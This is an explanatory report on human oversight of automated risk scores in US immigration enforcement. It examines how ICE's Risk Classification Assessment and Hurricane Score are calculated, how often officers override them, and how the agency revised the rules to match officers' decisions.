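# Human oversight of automated risk scoring in immigration enforcement

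## What automated scores do in immigration enforcement, and what overseeing them requires

Immigration enforcement means finding people who are not allowed to enter or remain in a country and deciding what to do about them. Officers decide whether to stop and search travellers, refuse them entry, arrest people, detain or release them, electronically tag those they release, and eventually remove people from the country. Software now informs many of these decisions. Some programs calculate a risk score, a number or level that estimates a risk such as absconding (disappearing before the case is over) or danger to the public. Others compare faces, check travellers against watchlists or suggest addresses where officers may find people to arrest. The agencies that use such software usually describe it as an aid and say that an officer makes the final decision. Human oversight means noticing when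 the software's output is wrong and doing something about it, both through that officer's decision and through the wider checks around it.

### Who takes the decisions

In the United States, two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carry out immigration arrests and detention. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) holds people for short periods at or near the border, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and detains people in the interior, according to the American Immigration Council's *Seeking Release from Immigration Detention* (2019). Lartey (2026), in *From Courthouse Arrests to ‘Re-Detentions,’ ICE’s Tactics Test Legal Limits*, reported a record 491,000 arrests in fiscal year 2026, more than 1,300 a day.

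Immigration detention is a civil measure, not a criminal sentence, and immigration officers make the initial decision to detain. When an immigration officer arrests someone for a criminal offence, DHS regulations require the officer to arrange a prompt appearance before a federal judge, according to the Congressional Research Service. For civil immigration arrests, however, immigration officials can issue ICE's warrants without a neutral magistrate's approval, a related Congressional Research Service brief explains.

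DHS then decides whether to keep the person in detention, generally within 48 hours if officers made the arrest without a warrant. To be released, the person must show that they are not a flight or security risk. Judging this requires a prediction, and ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) software recommends an answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law of Immigration Detention*, anyone who stays in detention may ask for a bond hearing before an immigration judge, who works for the Department of Justice. The judge can order release. DHS may also enrol people it releases in an Alternatives to Detention programme, which supervises them until their hearing (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

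Some people never reach that judge. Under expedited removal, a fast procedure for certain recent arrivals, the inspecting officer orders removal "without further hearing or review" unless the person asks for asylum or states a fear of persecution (statute quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *Why Immigration Detention Necessary*, which argues for detention). The Trump administration has also adopted a mandatory detention policy that denies bond hearings to many detainees. Hundreds of federal judges have ruled against it (Villagran, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, 2026), and the Supreme Court has agreed to review it (Associated Press, *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants*, 2026). The case could settle whether the government may hold tens of thousands of people without bond hearings (CBS News, *Supreme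 Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*, 2026). While the policy stands, the officer's first decision carries more weight, because in many cases no judge reviews it soon afterwards.

### What the software produces

It helps to sort these systems by what the officer receives, since each kind of output leaves a different job for the human.

A score is a number or level that software assigns to a person. From February 2019, ICE used one called the Hurricane Score for people in its Alternatives to Detention programme. An analyst or officer entered details of the case, and a statistical model trained on closed cases estimated the person's risk of absconding on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. The officer could weigh the score "along with many other factors" when adjusting a person's supervision, according to the inventory entry for DHS's *Hurricane Score*. FedScoop's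 *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in July that ICE had retired the tool.

A recommendation goes further than a score by naming an action, such as detain or release. The RCA makes recommendations, as does the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC), which proposes enforcement actions to caseworkers. An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the software's recommendation. The term fits a score alone less well, because an officer who gives light supervision to a person with a score of 5 contradicts no instruction. The agency may therefore have no record that anyone disagreed with the score.

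A hit is an automated flag that a traveller's data match a watchlist entry or a screening rule. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) describes how airlines in the European Union send booking data to a national Passenger Information Unit, which screens travellers against profiles and watchlists before the flight closes. An immigration officer then decides, based partly on the flag, whether the traveller may pass. Airport e-gates, by contrast, check the passport and face and open automatically. Border officials step in when the biometric check fails, so they check travellers the gate wrongly rejects but not those it wrongly admits.

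A match is a face recognition result indicating that two images probably show the same person. ICE's phone app Mobile Fortify photographs a face or captures fingerprints, sends them to CBP for comparison with government records, and displays possible matches with names and other details. ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the app's models, according to DHS's January 2026 inventory entry for *Mobile Fortify*. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* recounts how the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid.

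Officers use location leads and alerts to decide where to go. ICE's Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a Palantir product, uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. Officers then choose which leads to act on, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites evidence of a larger role, including internal ICE materials in which ELITE also maps potential targets and attaches a confidence score to a person's address, and sworn testimony that officers use it to find "target rich" areas. The same product can therefore supply both a lead and a score.

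### A case from data entry to decision

An invented case shows where people can step in. ICE has released Luis Ortega into its monitoring programme, and he reports through a phone app. In March he attends an appointment that a clerk marks as missed in his file. Anyone who compared the entry with the sign-in sheet could correct it in a minute, but nobody does.

In June an officer reviews Ortega's supervision. She enters his details into a tool that works much as the Hurricane Score did, and it returns a 4. It would have returned a 2 if his record had been correct. She can accept the score and order an ankle monitor, or she can open the file, call Ortega, find the mistake and leave him on the app. Her choice depends on how many other reviews she has that day, whether she knows how heavily a missed appointment counts, and what her supervisor expects of her. She orders the monitor. Her supervisor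 can reverse the order but sees the same uncorrected file and score.

Ortega learns about the monitor but may never learn about the score. He can complain to the officer, but he could not have appealed against the real Hurricane Score, because the DHS inventory entry ruled out individual appeals, citing "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance". An analyst who studies thousands of reviews might still catch the problem by noticing that one office records far more missed appointments than the rest. If the analyst misses it, the mistake can raise Ortega's score at his next review, because his ankle monitor would count against him. An article in Lawfare points out that the Hurricane Score took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, so intensive supervision made a high-risk classification more likely.

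### Four conditions of meaningful oversight

Ortega's officer had formal power over the outcome, but the error still went through. Oversight is meaningful only when the reviewer has the information, authority, time and motive to change a wrong output.

This definition draws on two academic frameworks, though neither uses exactly these four terms. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four requirements a person must meet to achieve it: causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. In their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible for the result, and fitting intentions make that responsible person effective. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list five preconditions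 for successful monitoring and intervening.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Enough knowledge to recognise a wrong output | Epistemic access | Availability, detection and interpretation of information |
| Authority | Real power to change the result | Causal power | Part of "oversight capability"; also depends on whether an intervention is feasible |
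| Time | Room to check before the decision takes effect | No separate condition; time pressure is an inhibitor | Part of the effort that makes an intervention feasible or not |
| Motive | A wish to find and correct errors | Fitting intentions | Willingness, a part of "oversight capability" |

The table has no separate row for self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as the reviewer's ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or a very dull task may prevent this. In a busy enforcement office, self-control depends largely on workload, which is a reason to treat time as a separate condition. In a small exercise described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer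 and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Overseers can have authority only on paper. Sterz and colleagues call the choices this leaves them "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that does not work. An officer who thinks a detainee is harmless, but whose agency's policy forbids release, is in a similar position. An overseer's motive can also fail for ordinary reasons. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who have to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand, and that people who use a system for their own work may have goals that conflict with checking it. An officer who both makes arrests and validates the leads for them has that kind of conflict.

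In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight to find patterns and repair the system, and compliance oversight to enforce rules and contracts. Ortega's officer did real-time oversight, while the analyst who might have spotted the careless office did systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control if it relies on the officer alone and gives her responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

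### Understanding, overruling and contesting

People often confuse three abilities that an oversight arrangement may provide. Understanding a score requires knowing what produced it and how far to trust it. Overruling it requires the power to act otherwise. Contesting it requires a way for the affected person, or someone acting for them, to challenge it from outside the agency's decision-making chain.

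Any of these can exist without the others. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), which a group of advocacy organisations signed, CBP checks identity documents when there is an issue with a face match, whereas ICE treats the app's result as definitive. An ICE agent under such a policy might understand that matches can be wrong and still lack the authority to set one aside. The officer with a Hurricane Score was free to disregard the number, but would struggle to judge it if she did not know what had raised it. A detainee can contest detention at a bond hearing, and the judge may order release without anyone correcting the score or the record behind it.

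Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag, affects the first two abilities. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, an agent might detain a citizen who is holding a valid passport because an app matched her face to another person's record. An agent who watches only for alerts from a surveillance tower might overlook a group of people that its software classified as animals.

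Experts disagree about how much human review can offset this influence. Federal policy requires safeguards such as testing, training and appeals for "high-impact" AI, and DHS has placed ELITE outside that category partly because officers "review and validate" its outputs. In the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls this reasoning a fallacy because officers cannot unsee an output, and border agents, who cannot scan the whole border, go where the towers' alerts direct them. Psychological research gives the argument some support. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high risk score works as an anchor, pulling the reader's judgment towards it and drawing attention to facts that fit. But they also cite cases in which human operators caught automated errors, so an output's influence is a reason to test human review but not enough reason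 to dismiss it.

### The case for using scores

The argument for automated scores is that they are more consistent and easier to audit than officers' judgment. Two officers can read the same file and reach different conclusions, and one officer may judge differently at the end of a long shift. Prejudice can also affect a decision, and may leave no trace in the file. A fixed model returns the same score for the same inputs, and an auditor can test it for unequal treatment by running thousands of past cases through it, which isn't possible with an officer's intuition.

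ICE's monitoring programme had thousands of participants, and DHS argued that the Hurricane Score also helped officers get through large amounts of case information faster, made reviews more consistent, and revealed patterns that a manual reading might miss. The more modest claim for ELITE is that it reduces the time spent copying addresses from badly formatted records. Faster review could in principle leave officers more time for difficult cases, if the agency does not give them more cases.

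These are real advantages, but each depends on the quality of the tool. A consistent model repeats the same mistake in every case that resembles Ortega's, while different officers would at least make different mistakes. The model also does not remove human bias if an officer can override it selectively. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that designers often build such systems to improve on human judgment and then appoint the same humans to supervise them. They add that overconfident people sometimes override accurate and fair outputs. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop she guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE in the way the agency intended.

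## How ICE's detention and absconding scores are calculated

ICE has used two scores, the RCA and the Hurricane Score. The RCA adds up points that officials assigned by hand and turns the totals into a recommendation to detain or release. The Hurricane Score came from a statistical model that derived its weights from past cases. An officer reviewing either score may see only a level, such as "medium" or 4, and how much she can learn from that level depends on what went into it.

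Outsiders know far more about the RCA, because researchers went to court to get its rules. In 2014 the law professor Kate Evans, the political scientist Robert Koulish and three colleagues requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act. DHS first replied that it had no records describing how the RCA measured risk. After the researchers sued, DHS signed a settlement the day before the Trump administration took office in January 2017. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the calculation from more than 1,700 pages of rules, training materials and memos. A companion article, *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021), adds data on 454,891 cases.

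### The four parts of the RCA

ICE piloted the RCA in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012 and extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Officers run it when they book someone into custody. The software fills in many fields from ICE and FBI databases, and the officer adds the rest from an interview. The software then assesses special vulnerabilities, whether detention is mandatory, risk to public safety and flight risk.

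The eleven special vulnerabilities are conditions that would make detention unusually harmful, including serious illness, pregnancy, infirmity in old age, sole care of a child and past torture. A vulnerability does not change a person's points, but it can change what the software recommends. Under the first rules, the software did not recommend detention for a vulnerable person unless the law required it or the person had come back after an earlier removal. It recommended release if both risk levels were low and otherwise left the choice to a supervisor.

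The switch works only if the officer notices the condition. Officers recorded a vulnerability for 6% of the people in the data that Koulish and Evans studied. Koulish and Evans consider this implausibly low, since 17% of the people were women and 37% came from Guatemala, Honduras or El Salvador, which many people leave to escape violence.

Mandatory detention covers people whom Congress requires DHS to hold, mostly because of certain criminal convictions. The software checks the removal charges an officer has entered, not the convictions themselves. If a charge is on its list, the software recommends detention without bond regardless of the person's risk levels. It still calculates those levels, and Koulish and Evans used them to show that nearly half of the people in mandatory detention had a low flight risk level, compared with about 30% of those ICE had chosen to detain.

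ICE's programmers also put violating a protection order on the list by mistake. This offence makes a person removable, but Congress left it out of the mandatory detention law. Evans and Koulish think the error may have led to thousands of wrong no-bond recommendations. ICE told these people in writing that they could not ask a judge for release, so they had to insist on a hearing anyway.

Public safety scores range from 0 to 53 points. Officials sorted offences into four grades of severity, worth 2, 4, 6 or 7 points. The software scores the charge that brought the person to ICE, then the most serious remaining conviction, which counts for less as it gets older. A moderate conviction is worth 4 points for five years and falls in steps to 1 point after fifteen years, while a high-severity one only drops from 6 to 5. Other convictions, repeated violent charges and past escapes add more points.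 An open warrant for a violent crime adds 5, and suspected gang membership originally added 7. Pending and dropped charges count, but dismissed ones do not.

Officials graded drink-driving and domestic violence as low severity, which normally meant 2 points. But they also named both "special public safety factors", which raised the score to 7, the same as for intentional homicide. When the same software recommended how securely to hold someone, it used the ordinary grade instead. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers knew the higher figure overstated the danger. A more charitable reading is that a drunk driver may threaten other road users without threatening other detainees. But the released records contain no evidence for choosing 7 over, say, 4.

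The flight risk score adds points for factors that raise the estimated risk and subtracts points for factors that lower it. The officer collects most of the information for the score in the interview. Under the first rules, three or more voluntary returns (departures without a formal removal order) added 5 points, and having no stable address added 2. Ties to the community subtracted points: 1 for a lawyer, 1 for a work permit, and 2 for a spouse or child with US citizenship.

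The software converts each total into a level and looks up the pair of levels in a table. These were the rules from 2012 to 2013 for people not in mandatory detention and without a special vulnerability:

| | Public safety low (0 to 4) | Public safety medium (5 to 11) | Public safety high (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight risk low (-5 or below) | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
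| Flight risk medium (-4 to 1) | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| Flight risk high (2 or more) | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

"Supervisor to determine" means the software makes no recommendation. Only one of the nine boxes led to release, and few people fell into it. Koulish and Evans found 2,101 people with two low levels among 170,437 cases from this period, or 1.2%. The software still recommended no-bond detention for 577 of them because of the mandatory detention rules.

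### Two worked examples

Suppose that police arrest an invented man, Marco Silva, for drink-driving in 2013 and hand him over to ICE. He has no other record. The arrest gives him 7 public safety points, although no court has convicted him. He lives with his family (-1), has been at the same address for years (-1) and has a son who is a US citizen (-2). The officer also records a history of substance use (+1). His flight risk score is:

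-1 - 1 - 2 + 1 = -3

Both of his levels are medium, so the software leaves the decision to the supervisor. His one arrest may have counted twice, because ICE told officers in its training materials to look at drink-driving charges when recording substance use. Even without the arrest, he would not have received a release recommendation. His public safety score would have been 0 and his flight risk score -4, one point short of low.

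Elena Ruiz, also invented, has no criminal record at all. Border agents have sent her back three times through voluntary return (+5). She moved in with a cousin two months ago, which counts as family in the area (-1) but not yet as a settled address (0), and she has a lawyer (-1). Her flight risk score is 3, which is high, and her public safety score is 0. The software recommends detention with the option of bond, and calculates the amount by adding the two scores and multiplying by $1,000:

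$1,000 × (0 + 3) = $3,000

With one more point for community ties, her bond under the formula would have been $1,000 lower. The formula gave an exact figure, but only as a suggestion. ICE told its officers that the formula did not replace local practice, and some field offices had a standard bond of $25,000 for anyone arrested for drink-driving.

### Nineteen versions

ICE could change the severity rating of an offence, the points for a factor, the boundaries between levels and the recommendation in each box. Evans and Koulish count 19 versions of the rules, some of them from the pilot, with major revisions in January 2014 and February 2015.

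The 2014 revision followed complaints from users. ICE headquarters wrote to field offices that the changes would bring the software closer to "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by its officers, so that supervisors would need to override it less often. The revision raised possession of most drugs from low to moderate severity and lowered the upper limit for a low public safety level from 4 points to 3. Someone with one drug possession conviction from the past five years went from 2 points, a low score, to 4, a medium one, and could no longer receive a release recommendation. Officers had already been detaining people with such records, and headquarters adjusted the scores to match. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the change on new crimes by people it had released.

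This reversed the usual purpose of a risk tool, which is to correct habits that evidence does not support. When an officer overrides a tool, either one can be wrong, and a designer who treats every override as the tool's mistake cannot tell which.

The revision also made some rules more lenient. It treated petty theft as less serious and gave family ties more weight. The software began recommending release for people with a low public safety level and a medium flight risk level. Koulish and Evans describe the 2014 algorithm as more restrictive, but their figures show that the share of people rated low on both measures rose from 1.2% to 5%. Some of that increase may reflect a change in whom ICE was arresting. The rules became stricter for people with a high public safety level and a medium or high flight risk level, because the software stopped recommending bond for them.

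The February 2015 revision went further. President Obama had announced new enforcement priorities in late 2014, with recent arrivals near the top, and ICE rewrote the flight risk points to match:

| Flight risk factor or level | 2012 to 2013 | 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more voluntary returns | +5 | +5 | Not counted |
| Fled or avoided removal after a final order | +1 | +2 | Not counted |
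| Lives with immediate family | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| Same address for six months or more | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| US citizen spouse or child | -2 | -3 | -1 |
| Has a lawyer | -1 | -1 | Not counted |
| Entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 | No such factor | No such factor | +14 |
| Low level | -5 or below | -2 or below | 1 or below |
| Medium level | -4 to 1 | -1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| High level | 2 or more | 3 or more | 9 or more |

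The tool no longer added a point if a person had once fled from a removal order. Abusing a visa added 7 points. A person who had crossed the border in 2014 received a high flight risk level because of the date alone. ICE also changed the table of recommendations so that the tool recommended detention without bond for a person with two medium levels.

The effect on any one person is hard to predict from the table alone, because the points and boundaries also changed. Silva would have had a low flight risk level under both the 2014 and 2015 rules, and with his medium public safety level, his case would still have gone to a supervisor for a decision. If he had abused a visa, the 7 extra points would have moved him back to medium flight risk, and the software would have recommended detention. It would also have recommended detention if he had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014,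 because his flight risk level would have been high. The 2014 rules would have sent Ruiz's case to a supervisor, while the 2015 rules would have recommended release if she had last entered before 2014.

In 2015, the public safety score for minor traffic offences dropped to 0 points, which helped people in states that deny driving licences to undocumented residents. Weapons and drug distribution offences began to score 7 points, the same as drink-driving. Suspected gang membership, which had fallen to 5 points in 2014, rose to 9, enough by itself for a high level. In one training example, a man receives the gang points even though the officer judged that he had strong ties to the gang in his teens but had since moved away from it.

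According to Evans and Koulish, ICE also ended all bond recommendations in 2015 and removed the release recommendation in 2017. An ICE spokesperson confirmed the 2017 change in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* but said, contrary to Evans and Koulish's account, that the software could still make recommendations on bond eligibility.

The 2015 rules can be defended on the grounds that an elected government may decide which groups to pursue first, and that software can help thousands of officers apply that decision evenly. The problem is labelling that priority as risk, because being a priority for arrest is not evidence that a person will disappear. Evans and Koulish cite court data in which most newly arrived asylum seekers attended their hearings. The Supreme Court has accepted civil immigration detention as a way to prevent flight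 and danger, and Evans and Koulish argue that a recommendation based on an entry date lacks this justification. They call their constitutional analysis preliminary, but ICE's own table of points makes clear that a recommendation could be based on an entry date.

### The missing evidence of accuracy

Validating a risk score means comparing it with what people later did. ICE could have taken everyone it released in 2013, grouped them by flight risk level and counted how many in each group missed a hearing. If people with a high level had missed hearings no more often than people with a low one, the points would have had no predictive value. The check would have been incomplete, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have absconded, but it could still have shown whether the points for a settled address or a lawyer were justified.

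Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of factors and weights, and for the evidence behind each revision, but received neither. An ICE guide states that the method follows "current industry standard risk assessment techniques" but does not explain that standard. Nothing in the released files links a risk level to a rate of absconding or reoffending, though this does not prove that ICE never tested the RCA. According to Evans and Koulish's guide to the files, the settlement required DHS to certify a complete search only for certain categories of records, and validation is not among the categories they list. Researchers who study the risk tools used in US criminal courts can commonly obtain such data and debate it.

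### How the Hurricane Score differed

ICE used the Hurricane Score for people it had already released into electronic monitoring. The Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, which runs this monitoring, covered nearly 200,000 people in September 2024, according to the *Letter from 140 Orgs to DHS* (2024).

For years, outsiders had to guess what the absconding score was for. Mijente's advocacy report *Automating Deportation* (2024) grouped it with the RCA as "seemingly AI-powered tools" that decide on release or the terms of monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis* called it a detention scoring program hosted by the RCA. DHS describes the score more narrowly, listing it only as an aid for periodic reviews of people already in the monitoring programme. The RCA records describe fixed rules and no trained model.

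DHS classed the Hurricane Score as a "quasi-binomial, binary classification" model. Binary means that each past case had one of two outcomes: the person absconded or did not. In its usual form, a model of this type gives each fact about a person a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

log(p / (1 - p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

Here p is the probability of absconding, each x is a fact such as the number of violations, each b is its weight, and b₀ is a starting value. Training finds the weights that best fit the old cases. The "quasi" part allows for outcomes that vary more than they would under the simple model. This changes the margin of error around the weights but not the weights themselves.

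DHS has not published the real weights, so this example uses invented ones to show how the wrongly recorded missed appointment could change Luis Ortega's score. The starting value is -2, each month in the programme subtracts 0.05, and each violation adds 1.2. After ten months with a clean record, Ortega's total is -2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. The clerk's mistake adds a violation, raising the total to -1.3 and the probability to about 21%. If level 2 covers 5% to 10% and level 4 covers 20% to 40%, his score rises from 2 to 4.

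Some of the inputs are public. Fortune (2024) reported on a letter from Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, to the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law. Hysen named the number of violations, the length of time in the programme and whether the person had a travel document. The department's 2025 inventory of AI systems also lists sex or gender and age as demographic variables.

The Hurricane Score was trained on the programme's closed cases, so its weights depended on what people had done rather than on what officials believed or wanted. This was an advantage over the RCA, but it did not make the score accurate. DHS does not explain how it defined absconding, which could mean anything from missing a few check-ins to disappearing completely. It also does not report how old the cases were, and a pattern from one year may not hold after the programme has taken in different people.

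The inventory entry reports pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and regular user training. These are more safeguards than the RCA files document, but the entry includes no error rate or test result that outsiders could use to judge them. DHS's chief AI officer, who is independent of ICE but not of the department, carried out the "independent review". DHS entered "not applicable" for a fail-safe.

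DHS acknowledged that a wrong score could make someone's supervision too strict or too lenient. As a remedy, it said that officers treated the score as one factor among many. Hysen made the same argument, writing that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance". The protection against a wrong score was therefore mainly the officer's judgment, so it matters how much officers could tell from the score.

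### What an officer can infer from the level

The RCA's review screen shows a supervisor the person's name, age, citizenship and case status, along with the result of each part of the assessment and the recommendation. Supervisors can open the individual factors, but ICE does not require them to. Supervisors who disagree with the recommendation must write a justification.

A supervisor can infer little about a person from the levels alone. Under the first rules, a medium public safety level could mean one drink-driving arrest without a conviction, a suspected gang tie, or several convictions for theft. The level did not correspond to any known probability of a new offence. After February 2015, a high flight risk level usually meant that the person had entered after 1 January 2014, but a supervisor who did not know the rules would believe that the software had found signs of a likely absconder.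 Evans and Koulish point out that the summary did not attribute the level to the entry date. A supervisor who opened the factors would see the date, but not whether recent arrivals abscond more often.

A Hurricane Score of 4 meant a higher estimated risk than a 3, but without published probabilities, an officer could not tell how much higher, or whether the risk was large at all. Suppose that 5% of all participants abscond, compared with 20% of those with the top score of 5. The score would be a useful predictor, but 80 out of every 100 people with a 5 would still comply, so an officer would be wrong to read a 5 as meaning that someone will probably abscond.

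Telling officers to weigh the score along with other factors creates another problem, because the score already includes some of those factors. Ortega's officer sees a 4, then a missed appointment in his file. The appointment seems to confirm the score, but the score was based on it. Unless she knows the inputs and their weights, she may count the same clerical mistake twice and feel more certain because she checked.

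## How often ICE officers overrule a detention recommendation

In the RCA software's first 17 months, ICE officers and supervisors chose something more lenient in only 2% of the cases where it recommended detention without bond. When it recommended bond, they refused bond about two times in three. A single override rate does not show this difference, yet ICE used such a rate to evaluate the software and then rewrite it.

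### The officer and the supervisor

The officer who completes the assessment marks whether she agrees with the assessment's recommendation and gives reasons if she does not. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and her comments and makes the final decision, as Koulish and Evans (2020) explain in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. An officer who wants to release someone therefore has to persuade her supervisor.

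ICE officers have to explain their decision in writing only when they disagree with the recommendation, so agreeing takes less effort. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, describe this as a deliberate "nudge". The Obama administration expected officers to be too ready to detain, so it gave them a default that they could reject with a little extra effort. The same design discouraged release once the default was detention for nearly everyone.

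In August 2013, ICE made the software issue an automatic detention decision for anyone in expedited removal, which let field offices skip the usual submission by one person and approval by another. ICE told the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) that the change was meant to save time. The assessment had 178 data fields, and completing and reviewing it could add several hours to an intake, according to DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention* (2015).

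### Overrides from 2012 to 2014

Between 30 July 2012 and the end of 2013, officers and supervisors overrode the RCA in 49,861 of 228,095 decisions, or 21.9%. The total includes 41,971 cases in which the software made no recommendation, so there was nothing to override. Without them the rate is 26.8%. An appendix to the DHS OIG report gives the outcome for each type of recommendation, from which the override rates in the last column follow:

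| RCA recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Detained, eligible for bond | Released | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 2.0% |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 64,892 | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 72.4% |
| Release | 1,558 | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 33.3% |
| None (supervisor to determine) | 41,971 | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | Not applicable |

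About 87% of the overrides made the outcome harsher, and nearly all of those replaced bond with detention without bond. Release recommendations were rare, and officers and supervisors followed two thirds of them.

From January to August 2014, the override rate was only 7.6%. ICE told the inspectors that it had achieved this by adjusting the scoring and the decision rules. The rate could have fallen because officers came to trust the software or because the software was changed to match their decisions. For example, if ICE had made the software recommend no bond for the 42,957 people in the table whom officers had refused bond, the override rate would have dropped from 21.9% to 3.0% without changing anyone's outcome.

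The actual revision in January 2014 was less crude, but it too brought the software closer to officers' existing decisions. The automatic decisions in expedited removal may also have lowered the override rate if ICE counted them in the total, because nobody could disagree in those cases.

ICE listed the override rate among its measures of the RCA's accuracy, efficiency and effectiveness. It also told DHS OIG that some overrides were desirable because supervisors needed discretion. The inspectors replied that ICE was measuring "whether the RCA's recommendations match the decisions officers would already make".

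An error-catch rate, the share of the software's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, would be more informative, but calculating it requires outside evidence of which outputs were wrong. The inspectors noted that ICE did not track how often immigration judges offered bond to people it had refused to release, or how often people absconded after a release recommendation. ICE objected that it had not designed the RCA to predict judges' rulings. That description is fair, but the rulings could still have shown where officers and the software were making the same mistake.

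### Dissent from low-risk ratings

Koulish and Calvo obtained records of 1.4 million RCA cases from 2012 to 2016 and compared how often ICE staff dissented from low and high public safety ratings. They call the difference "punitive bias" when staff dissent more often in low-risk cases. Under the RCA version in use around the 2012 election, staff dissented in 32.6% of low-risk cases and 17.8% of high-risk ones. Under the version from 2015 and 2016, the rates were 20.3% and 1.7%.

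The software did not always recommend release for people with a low public safety rating, since their flight risk level could still be high. Officers could also depart from its recommendations in either direction. But the inspectors' table suggests that in most early disagreements, officers chose a harsher outcome than the software recommended, which supports Koulish and Calvo's reading.

High-risk dissent fell partly because the rules changed. In 2012, the software often recommended bond for people it rated high-risk, and supervisors could be harsher by denying bond. After ICE ended bond recommendations in 2015, supervisors usually had no harsher option than the one recommended. The remaining 1.7% were probably mostly decisions to be more lenient.

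Koulish and Calvo used a method called Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to ask how much of the gap came from the cases themselves. It divides the gap into a part that measured differences explain, such as flight risk levels and office caseloads, and a remainder. For the later version, the calculation in percentage points was:

18.6 (total gap) = 8.7 (explained) + 9.9 (remainder)

For the earlier version, the remainder was 4.7 of the 14.9 points. Koulish and Calvo attribute it to officers' attitudes, but the method doesn't support so strong a claim, because the remainder also includes the effect of anything the model leaves out. For example, an officer may have read something worrying in a person's file that isn't in the data.

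Changes over time are better evidence that attitudes mattered. As the 2016 election approached, overall dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% while the scoring rules stayed the same. The mix of cases was also changing, but Koulish and Calvo still found a larger unexplained gap closer to the election. In the year after the 2012 election, dissent fell from 30% to just over 15%, again under a single version of the software. Some of that decline may have happened because officers were getting used to a new system.

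On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Dissent in low-risk cases averaged 26% in the weeks around that date, but rose to 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after that. The timing suggests a link, but two days include few cases. The size of the jump is also uncertain because the working paper gives average low-risk dissent for the period as 26% in its text but 7.4% in its statistical table.

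ICE twice made its risk-scoring rules harsher after officers disagreed with low-risk ratings. The first time was the revision of January 2014, when ICE listed fewer overrides as a goal in its memo. The second was in 2017. According to Koulish and Evans, overrides in cases with a low public safety rating rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May, then fell quickly in June when ICE removed the release recommendation. They conclude that officers trained the algorithm through their overrides.

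The evidence of this is weaker for 2017. *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (Government Executive, 2018) reports that ICE said it had edited the software to align its processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement. The order and the enforcement memos that followed it could have caused both the overrides and the edit.

### The edit of 5 June 2017

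After the edit, the RCA could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. It made two thirds fewer referrals and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. An ICE spokesman told Vice that deportation officers still always made the final custody decision, so the edit offered a way to test whether they were judging each person independently. If they were, they should have overridden many more detention recommendations than before, because the software was now recommending detention for people it would previously have recommended for release.

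Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers followed detention recommendations only slightly less often than before. When they tried to release someone against the software's recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule them, which undid some of the officers' corrections.

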